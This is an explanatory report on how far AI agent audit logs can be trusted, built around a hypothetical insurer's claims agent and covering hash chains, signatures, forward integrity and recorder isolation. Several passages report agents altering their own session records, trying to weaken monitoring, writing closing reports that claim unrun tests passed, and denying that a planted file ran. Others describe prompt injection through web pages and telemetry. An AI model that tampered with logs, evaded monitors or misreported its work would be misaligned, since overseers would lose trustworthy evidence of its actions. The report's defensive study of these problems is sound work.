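# Whom AI audit logs can be trusted against

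## What an AI audit log is and who might falsify it

An audit log is a dated record of events in a computer system. Organisations keep one so that people who were not present can later establish what happened. An AI audit log records what people asked an AI system, what it answered and, if it can act, what it did.

The record of actions matters most when the system is an agent, meaning an AI model that acts through software tools, together with the permissions its owner has given it. Agents send emails, query databases and issue payments, and when someone disputes one of those actions, the log is often the only account of it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability from auditability. Accountability means that an auditor can determine whether the system kept to the rules and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability means that the system leaves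 enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do that. Most of the difficulty is in making the evidence trustworthy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) ties trust in a record to who wrote it and who could change it.

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads a member's request for reimbursement, looks up the policy, asks for missing documents, then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a person. It takes 10,000 actions a day. The insurer is the deploying company, the organisation that puts the agent to work. A separate developer trained the model behind the agent and runs it. At each step, the insurer's servers send text to the developer's servers over the internet and get text back.

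### What one entry contains

An entry from the insurer's log might look like this.

| Field | Example | Where the value comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position and time | Entry 7,412 of 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC | Counter and clock of the insurer's server |
| Agent identity | claims-agent, version 3.2, with the name of the model | The insurer's configuration |
| Input | Claim 88-2041: knee scan, $1,150, invoice attached | The member, through the insurer's website |
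| Tool call and arguments | Set claim status; claim = 88-2041, status = refused, reason = no prior authorisation | The model's output |
| Result | Success; refusal letter in the queue | The claims database |
| Approval | None needed: rule 14, amounts under $2,000 | The insurer's configuration, or a reviewer's click |

Real formats come close to this but record less by default. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of the OpenTelemetry open standard for software monitoring, sets standard names for the agent's identifier, its version, the model and the conversation. OpenTelemetry also has a field for the arguments of a tool call. Recording the content of messages is opt-in. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes an event for every tool that finishes running. The event includes a timestamp, a sequence number, the tool's name, whether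 it succeeded and where the permission came from: a configuration rule, a script, or a user's one-off or standing consent. By default, it includes the size of the arguments but not the arguments themselves. The logs also omit the text of the user's prompt unless someone turns it on. If the user rejects a call, the logs contain an event for that decision but no tool-result event.

There are decent reasons for such defaults (the insurer's prompts are full of medical details), but they limit what the log can show. Without arguments, entry 7,412 would show only that the agent changed the status of some claim at 14:03. Nian and colleagues describe an action like that as covered but not recoverable. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry carries, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example,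 a log without amounts cannot show whether every refusal above $2,000 went to a reviewer. Missing context causes a similar problem. If a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent may rewrite it and get a person's approval on the second try. When the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy.

The approval field deserves the most suspicion. Zhao compares two made-up entries, one naming a grant (a numbered permission that a separate authorisation server issued and also logged) and the other holding only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window. Both look like approval, but the second relies entirely on the software whose conduct is in question. "Rule 14" in the insurer's entry has much the same weakness, since anyone who can edit the configuration can write such a rule.

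The harness usually writes the log, rather than the model. It is the program that runs the agent and passes the model's tool calls to the claims database. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept only an append-only log that the harness's own runtime wrote. The insurer's entries go from the harness to a log store that its IT department runs or rents. Engineers read them most, to find bugs, and security staff and internal auditors read them occasionally. A regulator or a court rarely sees them, and usually sees an export that the insurer prepares.

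### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

A log has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since they were written. Suppose the member with the knee scan complains in January, and a claims manager then changes "none needed: rule 14" to "approved by Dr Osei, 14:01" in the log store. The log no longer has integrity, and it wouldn't if the manager had deleted the entry instead.

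Completeness means that every event that should be in the log was recorded. Suppose the insurer's engineers switch off logging for reads of psychiatric notes, and the agent reads 4,000 of them over a weekend. This breaks completeness rather than integrity, because the entries were never written. Integrity is broken when someone removes an entry after it was written, as in the previous case.

Accuracy means that an entry matches what happened. Suppose the harness itself writes "approved by Dr Osei", although no doctor looked at the claim. The entry is false when written, even if nobody ever alters it. Financial auditors have long drawn a similar distinction. They test occurrence (whether the recorded events happened) separately from completeness (whether every event was recorded), and Zhao applies both concepts to agents. Accuracy is slightly stricter than occurrence, because an entry can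 record a real event but get its details wrong.

Integrity, the property that cryptography handles best, only protects a log entry from changes after it is written. Dai and colleagues showed this limit by adding a hash chain, which exposes later changes, to the record kept by a coding harness called aider. They then made the harness write false entries as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain verified on all 28. They tested only one harness, but the result hardly depends on the sample, because a hash chain computed over a false entry is still valid.

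Logs can also be incomplete or inaccurate without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or similar reasons, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model lacked tool calls the model had made, yet all 19 looked complete. According to OpenTelemetry's conventions, the field for the model's provider reflects the logging software's "best knowledge" and may differ from the actual provider.

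Careful reading does not make up for any of this either. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with clean ones. One AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. A second flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the clean ones. Panels of three human annotators, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the clean ones. The researchers had reworked their alterations until a strong model could not pick them out, so these rates apply to careful forgeries, which are the kind to plan for.

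### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string that serves as a fingerprint. Under the definitions in *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen fingerprint, or two different inputs that share one. If the manager changes $1,150 to $1,160, the entry's fingerprint changes too. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who can edit both the entry and the stored fingerprint can compute a new one. A hash therefore helps only if a copy of it is kept where the suspect cannot edit it.

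An authentication code adds a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute an entry's code, so if anyone else changes the entry, the code will no longer match. The same key makes and checks the code, so anyone who can verify an entry can also forge one. That is why NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* lists integrity among the protections but excludes non-repudiation, the property that stops a writer from later disowning what it wrote. If the insurer and its regulator shared such a key, the regulator could confirm that no third party had altered the log, but a court could not tell which of the two had written a given entry.

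Signatures solve that by using two keys. In NIST's *digital signature*, a private key signs and a public key verifies, so anyone can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can make one. Browsers use the same mechanism to check that they have reached the genuine website. A valid signature on entry 7,412 shows only that someone with the insurer's private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether the entry is true, when it was signed, or whether other entries once stood next to it.

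A seal is any of these devices, or a hash chain, used to make later changes to entries detectable. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before.

The signatures that seal a log can also become easier to forge as new attacks are found. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a new signature scheme, but affected no production system. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed further AI-found weaknesses in cryptography without naming the algorithms. According to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*, the companies see no immediate threat to the public, yet the Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of one common signature type in March 2027. Someone who can forge an old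 signature can also backdate an entry. An insurer that may have to rely on its log in court in 2036 therefore needs a way to re-seal old entries under a newer scheme before the old one is broken.

### Naming the adversary

The first step in designing or judging a log, before any choice of storage or cryptography, is to write down whose account the log must be able to contradict, and who must be convinced. At the insurer, at least four disputes could arise. The security team may suspect the agent of refusing claims without opening the attachments. Internal audit may suspect an insider, a person with legitimate access who acts against the organisation's rules, such as a manager who steers a cousin's claims through the agent. A regulator may suspect the insurer itself of inventing medical reviews. And the insurer may suspect the developer of serving a cheaper model since October without disclosing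 it. All four disputes would depend on the same log, which can be excellent evidence against the agent and still be worthless against the insurer.

| Adversary | What it can write | Keys it holds | What falsifying would bring it | When it can act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Its own messages and tool calls, which the harness copies into entries; also any file its permissions reach | None by design; any key lying within reach of its tools | A task that looks finished, or a broken rule that draws no correction | Before writing, by acting through a path that nobody logs; while writing, by a false account of itself; after writing, if it can reach the log |
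| Insider | Whatever the person's account reaches: prompts, settings, stored entries | Personal credentials; for an administrator, perhaps the signing key | Cover for fraud, snooping or a mistake | Before writing, by switching logging off; after writing, by editing or deleting; while writing, if the person maintains the harness |
| Deploying company | Harness, settings, log store and every export | All of its own, including the key that signs the log | Escape from fines, lawsuits and repayment of refused claims | At all four moments, including disclosure, when it chooses what each reader gets |
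| Developer | The model's behaviour and replies; its own records of requests | Its own signing keys and those of its servers | Concealment of a faulty or substituted model | Before writing, by changing which model answers; at every later moment for records it holds itself |

The timing column matters a lot in practice because a seal protects entries only after they are written. It has no effect if someone disabled the harness's log the day before, and it doesn't stop a company from giving a regulator one set of entries and a court another.

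How much the agent can write depends on how well it is separated from its harness, and that separation is often poor. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer and the agent's runtime to the kernel, the protected core that controls what users can access. They tested four popular open-source agents, and all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so none had the equivalent of a kernel. An attacker who subverts the part that reads incoming text is then already at the level that guards the files, including any log on the same machine. The four are general-purpose assistants that run on users' own machines. An insurer's agent may well run in a more restricted environment, but that is something to check.

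An insider can change log settings more easily than log entries. According to Anthropic's documentation, a configuration file inside a Claude Code project can turn off log export unless a higher-priority setting overrides it. An insider who does this leaves a gap in the log rather than an altered entry, and the gap looks the same as a period with no activity.

The table has no row for an outside attacker because an attacker gains the same powers over the log as the person or system they take over. One who steals an administrator's password belongs in the administrator's row, and one who hijacks the agent with instructions hidden in an invoice belongs in the agent's row.

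### Adversaries who cooperate

Parties in different rows can also act together. An insider and an agent are the easiest pair to combine, because the agent needs no motive. If the insider lacks permission to delete a log but the agent has it, the insider can get the log deleted with a single instruction to the agent.

The pair that matters most to regulators is the deploying company, here an insurer, and the agent's developer. While their interests diverge, each can check the other. The insurer has its log, and the developer may have its own copy of the requests and replies, so if one falsified its record, the other's would contradict it. But a finding that the agent wrongly refused thousands of claims would hurt both, and then neither has a reason to expose the discrepancy. When a developer deploys its own agent, a single company holds both roles. If the two collude, the remaining evidence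 is what others hold: the member's refusal letter, the hospital's invoice and the bank's list of payments.

Independent records should therefore be counted by who controls them, and a longer list of logs can mislead. Zhao's worked case compares an agent's log with logs from an authorisation server and a mail gateway. Different teams run the three, so the comparison is strong evidence against the agent and the team behind it. But all three teams work for the same firm, so if the firm is the suspect, the three records count as one. It helps to identify the smallest group that could defeat a proposed protection by colluding. For a log that the insurer signs with its own key, that group is the insurer alone.

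### "Tamper-proof" against whom

Vendors sell "tamper-proof" logs, but the term is meaningless unless someone specifies who might tamper with the log. A log is tamper-proof against the agent if the agent cannot write to the log store. The insurer's signature also protects the log against employees who lack the signing key. Neither measure protects it against the insurer, which wrote the log and can rewrite and re-sign it.

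Common ways of grading logs obscure who might falsify them. Nian and colleagues rank integrity protection on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed). At the top level, outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system. This is a reasonable ranking of tools, but it doesn't account for whose key signs the log, so a log signed by the suspect gets the highest grade.

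Zhao examines "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as one of six claims that operators commonly make. To support it, an auditor needs to check the seal against keys and a fingerprint of the log that another party holds, and test completeness against a record that the agent does not write. Even then, by Zhao's analysis, the evidence can show at most that tampering would have left a trace, not that the log is tamper-proof, and it can't establish anything about events that no second record covers. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a chained and signed log verifies without a fault and lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signature does not help determine whether the agent sent the fourth by another route, the log lost an entry, or a person used the account.

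### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Government advice on agents has so far concentrated on the first row of the table. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued joint guidance, as announced by CISA (2026), the American cyber defence agency. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) describes several ways an agent can make a log unreliable. In one scenario, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In another, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, and approves payments under the agent's identity. The resulting logs look legitimate, since nobody edited them and the agent's account did make the payments, but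 they don't show who was behind the payments. The agencies also warn that one compromised agent in a group can alter logs directly.

Their remedies are sensible but limited. They recommend that operators isolate agents in enclaves "with no write access to logs", hold any request to delete logs until a human approves it, and use several independent monitoring systems to compare what agents report with what system logs show. Isolation prevents an agent from altering the log after it is written, but not from making false statements that the harness faithfully records. Human approval would have stopped the firewall deletion, provided the approver was not the insider who requested it, but the recommendation does not specify this. The approval requirement also would not catch an administrator who deletes the log directly rather than through an agent.

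The agencies ask for cryptography to sign commands, check the integrity of task definitions and prove that an agent is running unmodified code. They ask for no comparable protection of the logs and do not suggest that anyone outside the organisation should hold a copy. The omission makes some sense because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write for organisations that want to defend their own systems and do not suspect themselves. But a regulator, or a member whose claim was refused, does suspect the organisation and can infer little from an insurer's statement that it follows the guidance. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the insurer's claims agent.

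## Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The Five Eyes agencies tell operators to give agents no write access to logs, but many agents run without that protection. Most open-source, general-purpose agents of the kind Pirch and colleagues studied keep their log in a simple JSON file, a plain-text format, which the agent's own tools can overwrite. The researchers tried to tamper with the logs of four test agents, acting as an attacker who could only send the agent messages, and succeeded with three. One of the three, NemoClaw, runs the whole agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's core program files but did not protect the log, which was inside the sandbox with the agent. The researchers used default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts, so the result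 shows that tampering is possible but not how often it happens in practice. In other 2026 tests, most coding agents with full file access could alter their own session records.

OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs and weaken monitoring of internal workloads, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The agents' written reasoning still showed what they were doing in those cases.

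So far, agents that misbehave seem to be fairly bad at hiding it. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that recent incidents, including one that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces, logs and other telemetry (the measurements and event records that software sends out as it runs). In one case Rein cites, an OpenAI agent reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is good news, but it comes only from incidents that somebody noticed, which would not include those where an agent hid its misbehavior well.

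The margin may also be shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one simulated test, according to 凤凰网科技, a monitor that read only the models' actions missed recent models more often than earlier ones, though it caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* found that existing techniques largely work for today's systems,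 although the experts it interviewed disagreed about whether watching actions would be enough to prevent harm.

These findings are about reading a record, which is a separate problem from protecting it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reader may be unable to tell this even from an intact log. But if live monitors catch less, investigators will more often have to work out afterwards what happened, and they will need a record that the agent could not edit.

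### Where to capture events

The insurer can record its claims agent's work at six points. At almost all of them, the agent writes part of the record, because it writes the replies and chooses the arguments of its tool calls. The last column shows whether the agent can also change or delete entries.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Can the agent alter the record? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
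| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent mentions in its closing message | Everything it leaves out or gets wrong | Yes, the agent is its author |
| Harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls, results, approvals | What a program does once the harness has started it | Yes, if its tools can reach the log file |
| Gateway for model calls: a server that relays text between harness and model | Every prompt and reply that passes through, including the tool calls the model asks for | Whether the harness carried out a call, and to what effect | No, if the gateway runs on another machine under its own credentials |
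| Gateway for tool calls: a server that relays calls to systems such as the claims database | Arguments, results, the account used | Why the agent made the call; actions that take another route | No, on the same condition |
| Operating system of the agent's machine | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Purpose; effects on other machines | Not from an ordinary account, but yes with administrator rights |
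| Network | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | Content, which is usually encrypted; anything that stays within one machine | No, if the recorder is separate equipment |

The agent's own report is what people read most, and it is a poor record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing messages with the logs of their tool calls in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, while the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to leave things out, but claims with no support in the log are more worrying. In one report, an agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had run none. In another, an agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared repository when the log contained no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich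 checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had picked the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so this result does not give an error rate for reports in general. They also found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done.

Logging in the harness captures more of the meaning of an agent's actions than logging at any other point. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which five agents each load a logging kit at start-up. The kit records each agent's model calls and tool calls in that agent's own log. It is designed for tracing a wrong answer to the step that produced it, and it does this well. But the kit runs inside the software it records, so its log is only as safe as the account that software runs under.

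A harness log also covers only the activity that passes through the harness. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, takes the agent's activity beyond what the harness can monitor. The harness records that a script ran successfully, but not which files the script opened or where it sent them.

A gateway for model calls would have kept the replies that SWE-agent's harness rejected without recording, because replies pass through the gateway before they reach the harness. But it would not show whether claim 88-2041 was actually refused. The insurer needs a gateway for tool calls to show that, since it receives both the instruction to set the claim's status and the database's answer. The tool-call gateway covers every change the agent makes to a claim only if there is no other way into the database. The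 insurer can arrange that by giving the database password to the gateway and not to the harness or the agent.

Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight, a recorder that works at the level of the operating system. It uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. One set of probes reads the agent's exchanges with the model on the agent's machine, where the text is not encrypted. Another records which programs start, which files they open and what they connect to. AgentSight links the two streams by tracing each program back to the agent that launched it, looking for system events within a fraction of a second of a model's reply, and matching file names or addresses in the reply with those in the events. In one test, a hidden instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and showed the whole sequence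 from web page to transmission. It slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three tasks.

Records at this level can contradict an agent's own account. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders where a planted file could run in place of the software module they meant to load. The planted file ran in 62 trials, and agents mentioned the problem in their final reports in 13 of them. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the file had run, but independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times.

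Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries where AgentSight records "tamper-proof", which is too strong, because AgentSight runs on the agent's own machine and an agent with administrator rights there could switch it off. A recorder of this kind also has to follow every program the agent starts, including those in containers (packaged environments that run apart from the main system), and Pirch and colleagues had to extend theirs to do so. Such a recorder also captures little of what matters to an insurer. At 14:03 it would show a connection from the harness to the gateway, but not that the connection concerned somebody's knee scan.

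A recorder on the network captures even less, because it normally receives only encrypted traffic. Its advantage is that it can run on equipment where the agent has no account. It is useful for detecting when the agent's machine contacted an address it should not have contacted.

Few systems record both inside and outside the harness. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen approaches to logging and lists only four that intercept events at an outside boundary. Two of those also keep detailed records from inside. One reason is that outside records are hard to attribute. A gateway's record of a database call may not show which claim, or which of several agents, the call belonged to. Matching is easier if the harness attaches an identifier to every call. If the claims agent can only use a fixed set of database tools, the harness and a tool gateway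 together cover nearly everything it can do. If it can also run scripts, for instance to pull figures out of invoices, the insurer needs the operating system's record too.

### Isolating the recorder

After the insurer chooses its capture points, it has to separate the recorder, the program that stores the entries, from anything the agent controls.

The first step is to run the agent's tools under an operating-system account that cannot write to the log, the recorder's program files or the settings that turn logging on and off. Ordinary operating systems have supported this for decades. Pirch and colleagues list strict permissions on the log folder, files that accept only additions, and mandatory access control, under which central rules override whatever a file's owner has allowed. They recommend that only the runtime, which is the harness in the insurer's case, should be able to write to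 the log. This only helps if the harness and the tools run with different privileges, and in all four agents they tested, the two ran with the same privileges. The separate account also achieves nothing if the agent can read a configuration file that contains the password for the log store. The insurer can check all this by signing in with the agent's account and trying to edit, rename and delete a test log, all of which should fail.

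The next step is to send each entry to another machine as soon as it exists. The connection should be one-way, so that the receiving machine accepts new entries but gives the sender no command to change or delete old ones. Where the stakes justify the expense, a data diode enforces this in hardware by letting data pass in only one direction. The claims agent takes an action about every nine seconds, so if the harness sent its entries in hourly batches, about 400 of them could exist only on the agent's own machine. It is safer to send one entry before each tool call, stating what the agent is about to do, and a second with the result. Then even if an action wrecks the harness, the other machine already has the entry sent just before it.

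The store on the receiving machine should be append-only, accepting new entries but blocking changes to existing ones for a set period. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) keeps append-only logs in a separate environment that the agents cannot access. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that keeping full content is expensive at scale and advises storing identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the content. This is reasonable as long as the content is also out of the agent's reach. If the scanned invoice stays in a folder that the agent can edit, the hash will reveal a change but cannot be used to restore the original.

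None of this helps if entries stop arriving. The harness should therefore number its entries and send a short "still running" message every minute, even when there is nothing to log. The alarm should be on the receiving side, where the agent cannot turn it off. At the insurer's usual pace, about 35 actions should arrive every five minutes, so five minutes of silence on a working day is reason enough to call somebody. In a stricter design, the tool gateway refuses each call until the log store confirms that it holds the matching entry. A logging fault would then stop the payment of claims. Some insurers may not accept that for routine reimbursements, but it seems justified for large or irreversible payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise assigns log protection and alerts on audit data to the deploying company. A steady stream of messages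 shows only that the harness is running, and it may still be leaving actions out of the log.

### Treating logged text as untrusted

An agent that cannot edit the log can still put text into it, and so can anyone who sends the agent a document. The insurer's log contains members' messages, invoices from hundreds of clinics and the agent's own replies. The agent or an outsider may have written some of that text with the log's reader in mind. Rein advises treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and actions as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical.

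The danger is greatest when the reader is an AI, which is common now that companies use one model to monitor another. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment with agents that manage computer systems and read telemetry to find faults. Attackers sent crafted requests that left misleading text in the telemetry. The agents acted on that text and compromised the systems they managed. A filter that used the telemetry's structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance.

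Filtering should change only the reader's copy and leave the original unchanged, because a cleaned entry is no longer evidence of what the agent received. The recorder should keep its own fields, such as the time and the account, separate from free text so that a sentence in an invoice cannot be mistaken for a log entry. The program people use to view the log should show logged text as plain characters and never run code or open links found in it.

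Filters will miss things, and Pirch and colleagues note that current language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The reading AI's permissions therefore matter more than the filter's quality. An AI that can only read entries and file a report can still be fooled into filing a wrong one, but if it can also approve payments or delete logs, an attacker can use it as a second agent to do so.

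### The people who run the recorder

All these measures take control of the log away from the agent and leave it with whoever administers the recorder. At the insurer, a handful of people in the IT department hold the administrator account on the log machine, set how long log entries cannot be deleted, and decide who gets the alarm. An append-only setting restricts the agent because the agent cannot change it, but a person who can change it can still alter or delete entries.

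The separation can also break down later without anyone deciding to end it. If an administrator lets an AI agent do routine maintenance under the administrator's own account, an agent can write to the log store again. That agent may run on the same model as the claims agent. No agent should have access to the log machine, including those the IT department uses.

With all of this in place, the claims manager from the knee-scan case could still change "none needed: rule 14" to "approved by Dr Osei" if just one administrator cooperated.

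## Sealing entries against insiders

Access rules cannot stop the administrator who sets them from helping the claims manager. But the insurer can seal each entry when it arrives, so that a later edit leaves a trace. How well sealing works against insiders depends mostly on which keys they can access and when.

### A hash chain over four entries

The draft agent-logging standard *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which expired in September, describes the usual way to build a hash chain. The logging software writes the complete previous entry in a standard form, so that the same data always produces the same bytes, then hashes those bytes and stores the hash in the new entry. The four entries below are chained this way, with invented four-character hashes in place of real 64-character ones.

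| Entry | Content | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint a verifier computes for this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claim 88-2040 paid, $90 | None | 5e1c |
| 2 | Claim 88-2041 refused; approval: none needed, rule 14 | 5e1c | a907 |
| 3 | Refusal letter for 88-2041 sent | a907 | 3bd2 |
| 4 | Claim 88-2042 paid, $310 | 3bd2 | c46f |

Suppose the administrator changes only the approval in entry 2, which changes that entry's fingerprint from a907 to, say, 71e8. A verifier then checks each entry in order. Entry 2 still holds 5e1c, which matches the fingerprint of entry 1. Entry 3 still holds a907, but the verifier computes 71e8 for entry 2, so this check fails. The check between entries 3 and 4 passes because entry 3 is unchanged. Sharif writes that a modification invalidates all later hashes, but under the draft's own verification steps only this one comparison fails,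 which helpfully shows where the edit is. An edit to entry 4 would go unnoticed until entry 5 exists, because no other entry holds its fingerprint yet.

Deleting or swapping entries breaks the chain in the same way. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes tests of a recorder for agents' tool calls that combines a hash chain with further protections. On synthetic workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

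But an administrator who knows about the chain will repair it. Writing 71e8 into entry 3 changes that entry's fingerprint, so the administrator must also update the value in entry 4, and then every check passes. The only remaining difference is that entry 4's fingerprint is no longer c46f, which reveals the change only if someone outside the administrator's control kept a copy of c46f.

Sharif estimates that standardising and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds. If the member complains 60 days after the refusal, the administrator has to redo some 600,000 entries, so the repair takes little more than a minute. Signing each entry adds one or two milliseconds, so re-signing them all would take 10 to 20 minutes, provided the administrator can use the signing key. Administrators often can, because the logging software needs the key for every new entry and the simplest place to keep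 it is on the log machine.

### Forward integrity

A fixed key that seals today's entry can also seal a new version of last month's. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described changing the key regularly and destroying the old one. Their goal was forward integrity, which means that someone who takes over the log machine and finds its current key still cannot forge entries from before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the full procedure.

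The log machine starts with a random secret key, A_0, and a trusted machine elsewhere holds a copy. For each entry j, with content D_j, the log machine then does the following:

1. It extends the hash chain: Y_j = H(Y_(j−1), D_j).
2. It computes an authentication code over the new chain value: Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j).
3. It stores D_j, Y_j and Z_j.
4. It computes the next key: A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
5. It erases A_j.

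Hash functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The trusted machine can therefore compute any later key from A_0 by hashing repeatedly, while the log machine, which has only the current key, cannot recover earlier ones. The complete design also encrypts each entry under a key derived from A_j so that an intruder cannot read old entries, which is useful when they mention diagnoses.

Suppose an engineer at the insurer takes control of the log machine just before it writes entry 6,000. The engineer wants to change entry 4,200, which records that the agent refused a claim a doctor should have reviewed. The machine's memory contains A_6000, which is A_4200 hashed 1,800 times. The code on entry 4,200 depends on A_4200, so to forge a new code the engineer would have to reverse the hash function 1,800 times, and reversing it even once is infeasible.

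If the engineer edits entry 4,200 anyway, its text no longer matches the chain value Y_4200 stored beside it. The engineer can fix that mismatch by recomputing the chain from that point, but this changes every value from Y_4200 to Y_5999, so 1,800 stored codes no longer match. From entry 6,000 on, the engineer has the right keys and can make valid codes for the altered chain.

Those valid codes can mislead an auditor. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct code on any chain value in effect authenticates all earlier entries, so in their procedure an auditor sends the trusted machine only the latest chain value and code. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that this fails after a break-in. If the auditor checks the log at entry 6,500, the latest code verifies because the engineer made it with a genuine key, over a chain that includes the false entry 4,200. The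 procedure doesn't check the 1,800 broken codes still in the log.

The trusted machine should therefore check every code. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) counts this as a weakness of the design, because checking one entry means deriving all the keys before it, so the work grows with the log. That may well matter for small sensors, but at Sharif's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, deriving the keys for a year of the insurer's log (3.65 million entries) would take about 37 seconds.

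I would be easy to overrate the protection, because it depends on the old keys really being gone.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the log machine can erase a key irretrievably, but this is doubtful on a virtual machine. A routine midnight snapshot copies the memory, including the key, and an administrator with that snapshot can derive every key for the following day. The log machine should be excluded from ordinary backups or keep its key in a separate device.

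This design also fits the insurer's problem imperfectly, because Schneier and Kelsey mainly had in mind an attacker who takes over a machine at a particular moment, whereas an administrator has had access all along. An administrator who copied the key at entry 1 can rewrite everything after it. Forward integrity works well against insiders who find a reason to falsify entries only later. The claims manager is one of them, because the member complains in January, after the machine erased the key for entry 7,412 in November. It works poorly against someone who planned ahead, so to stop that person the insurer has to keep the key away from administrators altogether.

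### Cutting off the end, and other gaps

An insider can delete the newest entries instead of changing old ones. Ma and Tsudik consider this natural for an intruder, because the newest entries describe the break-in. Suppose entries 5,981 to 5,999 show the engineer getting into the log machine. If the engineer deletes those 19 entries, the remaining 5,980 all still verify, because each entry depends on earlier entries but not on later ones.

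The engineer cannot continue the log from there, because the next entry would need a code made with the key A_5981, which no longer exists. Schneier and Kelsey also require a special final entry to close a log, and that entry needs the same key, so the log looks as if the machine had crashed.

People will notice only if they expect more entries. Ma and Tsudik note that most logs record events at irregular intervals, so the trusted machine cannot know how long the log should be. They think writing entries at a fixed rate would waste resources. The waste would be small at the insurer, where the harness already sends a "still running" message every minute. Sealing those messages too adds 1,440 entries a day to the 10,000 and makes a gap of more than a minute or so noticeable.

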